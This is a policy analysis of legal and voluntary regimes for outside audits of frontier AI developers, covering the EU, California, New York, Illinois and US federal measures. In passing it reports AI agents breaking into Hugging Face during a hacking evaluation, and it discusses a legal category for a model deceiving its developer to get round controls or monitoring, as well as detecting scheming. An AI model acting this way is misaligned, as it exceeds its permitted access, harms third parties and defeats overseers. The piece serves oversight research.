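Under the code, both the company's own staff and outside evaluators test a model. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. Because evaluators are scarce, companies may be able to use the second exception often. Evaluators should get enough time and access for the job. Access can include activations, gradients, logits, the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest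 safeguards. But the code calls only for as much access as is appropriate, so a company can still argue that a particular test doesn't need the activations.

To protect model weights, each signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers other than states. The code doesn't require a particular level on RAND's scale, so an auditor has to judge both whether the goal suits the model and whether the company meets it. The code exempts models less capable than one anybody can download, since stealing them would add little danger.

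The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, has the strongest right of access. It can demand documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. An auditor hired by the developer has none of these powers.

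### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the legislature passed a narrower law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which includes their practices for protecting unreleased weights. They must also describe any third-party evaluations before releasing a new model, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. A developer that had no such evaluations can comply by saying so.

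New York's RAISE Act has a similar structure. Advocates pushed for outside audits in both states without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only each state's attorney general can enforce its law, so an auditor who is refused access can't sue for it under either one.

In September 2026, California added rules for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. A rule against reviewing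 one's own work would probably have kept Irregular out of the review of the hacking-test environments it had built for Anthropic.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state recognises certain auditors as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but one gives them a reason to, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies, which would give them far more access than the laws do.

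### Why California law did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Illinois adopted almost the same definition, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how much it leaves out. An incident counts only if it falls into one of four groups:

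- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

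The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries, and public accounts don't suggest damage near $1 billion. Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. But the agents were taking a hacking test, and Goyal and colleagues read the law as excluding behaviour in an evaluation. The Illinois wording leaves some room to argue otherwise, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to make the agents deceive the company. Even then, a regulator would have to show that any deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

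The definition has an even more obvious gap for stolen weights. If a thief copied a whole frontier model, the developer would have to report the theft under this rule only if someone died or was injured as a result. The EU's code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives signatories five days to make a first report. The usual reporting deadline is 72 hours in Illinois, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents the definition leaves out.

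### The audit that Illinois will require

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law's yearly audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The audit is narrower than the safety audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on risk management and disclosure. Those rules let the developer write its own framework. A framework might promise to protect the weights against professional hackers looking for an easy target (SL2 on RAND's scale). The auditor could then correctly report that the developer keeps this promise, even if a criminal syndicate could steal the model.

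The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. The Act's audit rules do not mention activations, fine-tuning or the right to run a model. An auditor could argue that checking a developer's risk assessments requires repeating some of the developer's tests, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents. The auditor should settle this in the contract, well before the work starts.

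The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Requiring on-site work is a reasonable way to protect weights. Restrictions on notes are more worrying, because an auditor needs working papers to support the conclusions. Legislators evidently expected auditors to keep some, since the law exempts auditors' notes and working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state.

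The Act is stricter about independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. This could rule out some current arrangements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, will pay for the work directly, and already runs a joint business group with the firm. The Act allows the payment, but the joint business group might count as a financial interest.

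Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, and the developer can keep its redactions even when they ask for access to the report. They may therefore be unable to check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

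Under the Illinois law, the fine for a first violation can't exceed $1 million, which is about the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. A headline in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at a rate of nearly $70 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million in under eight minutes, and the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2.1 billion. The Illinois fine alone gives a large company little reason to obey the law, though it might still do so to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit.

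### The White House accord and federal testing

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. NDTV Profit reports that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

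Under the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, the auditor is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended". A control can work as intended and still be too weak. The accord's four layers cover what models might do, including hacking other systems, but do not mention protecting model weights from theft.

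The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that they also have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who takes one of these jobs should ask for the contract to include standards and an end date, along with the access and publication rights that the accord leaves out.

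The federal government also tests models itself, by agreement with developers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that an executive order in June set up voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the framework for these reviews, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that it covers closed models and excludes those with open weights. Companies were reportedly told to hand over nearly finished models, rather than the early checkpoints that Apollo wants for detecting scheming.

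### Bills before Congress

Three federal proposals could give outsiders more access, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would do the most for access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
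- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give the regulator leverage over a company that refused to cooperate.
- **The FRONTIER Act** has "Independent Evaluation" in the full title of its July text, but the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

A law meant to prevent theft of model weights would have to apply during training and to models the company uses only internally, because approval before release would come too late. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit requirement would remain in force.

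### Whether access should be a legal right

Under voluntary terms, the company under audit can decide what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish, as Tom's Guide points out. It can also decline to invite them back, and Wijk and colleagues admitted that this pressure had affected their judgement calls on the Hugging Face report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry cannot be expected to simply assess itself (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

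More public disclosure would not solve this problem because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and only experts can interpret them. Someone outside the company therefore needs a right to see what the public can't. Applying the same duty to every company would also protect those that accept scrutiny from being undercut by rivals that refuse it. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so at least one large developer sees an advantage in binding rules.

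A statute can also limit the government. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of model releases without clear authority from Congress, through a secret process that works like a licensing system. Published rules would make it harder for a president to use a safety review to reward friends or punish critics.

Supporters of voluntary terms can answer that good standards do not exist yet. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because national and international standards were still developing and separate state rules could add to a patchwork. In its letter on SB 813, the association argues that companies can use impact assessments and risk management programmes without the problems third-party audits create. This is a fair point about duplicated paperwork, but it is much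 weaker for frontier models, because a company that writes its own impact assessment is judging itself.

Voluntary agreements can also take effect sooner than laws and give auditors more access. METR already has nearly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessors, more than a year before Illinois will require any audit. The Illinois law may not guarantee that much access. A legal minimum does not have to prevent such agreements, but a company might offer only the minimum once it exists.

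Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials also distrusted the leading evaluation groups because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Auditors can partly address these doubts by publishing methods that others can repeat. A law could help by letting several qualified organisations compete for the work, provided that companies can't pick the most lenient one.

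AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that the accord describes what the largest companies already do, so turning it into law would burden only their smaller competitors. Costs do fall unevenly, since a $1 million audit takes 0.2% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold and about 0.0014% for one with $70 billion in revenue. But companies below the threshold are exempt from the yearly audit, and 0.2% is a modest price for checking a model that could help someone build a weapon.

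The case for a legal right to access is stronger than the case for writing test methods into law. Auditors will need access, freedom to disclose a refusal of access, and independence from the developer whatever form the next models take, but a list of required tests could be out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest leaving detailed standards to a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It could revise its standards quickly, subject to the government's approval, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. They also want governments to require audits of their AI suppliers, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept scrutiny before a general law takes effect.
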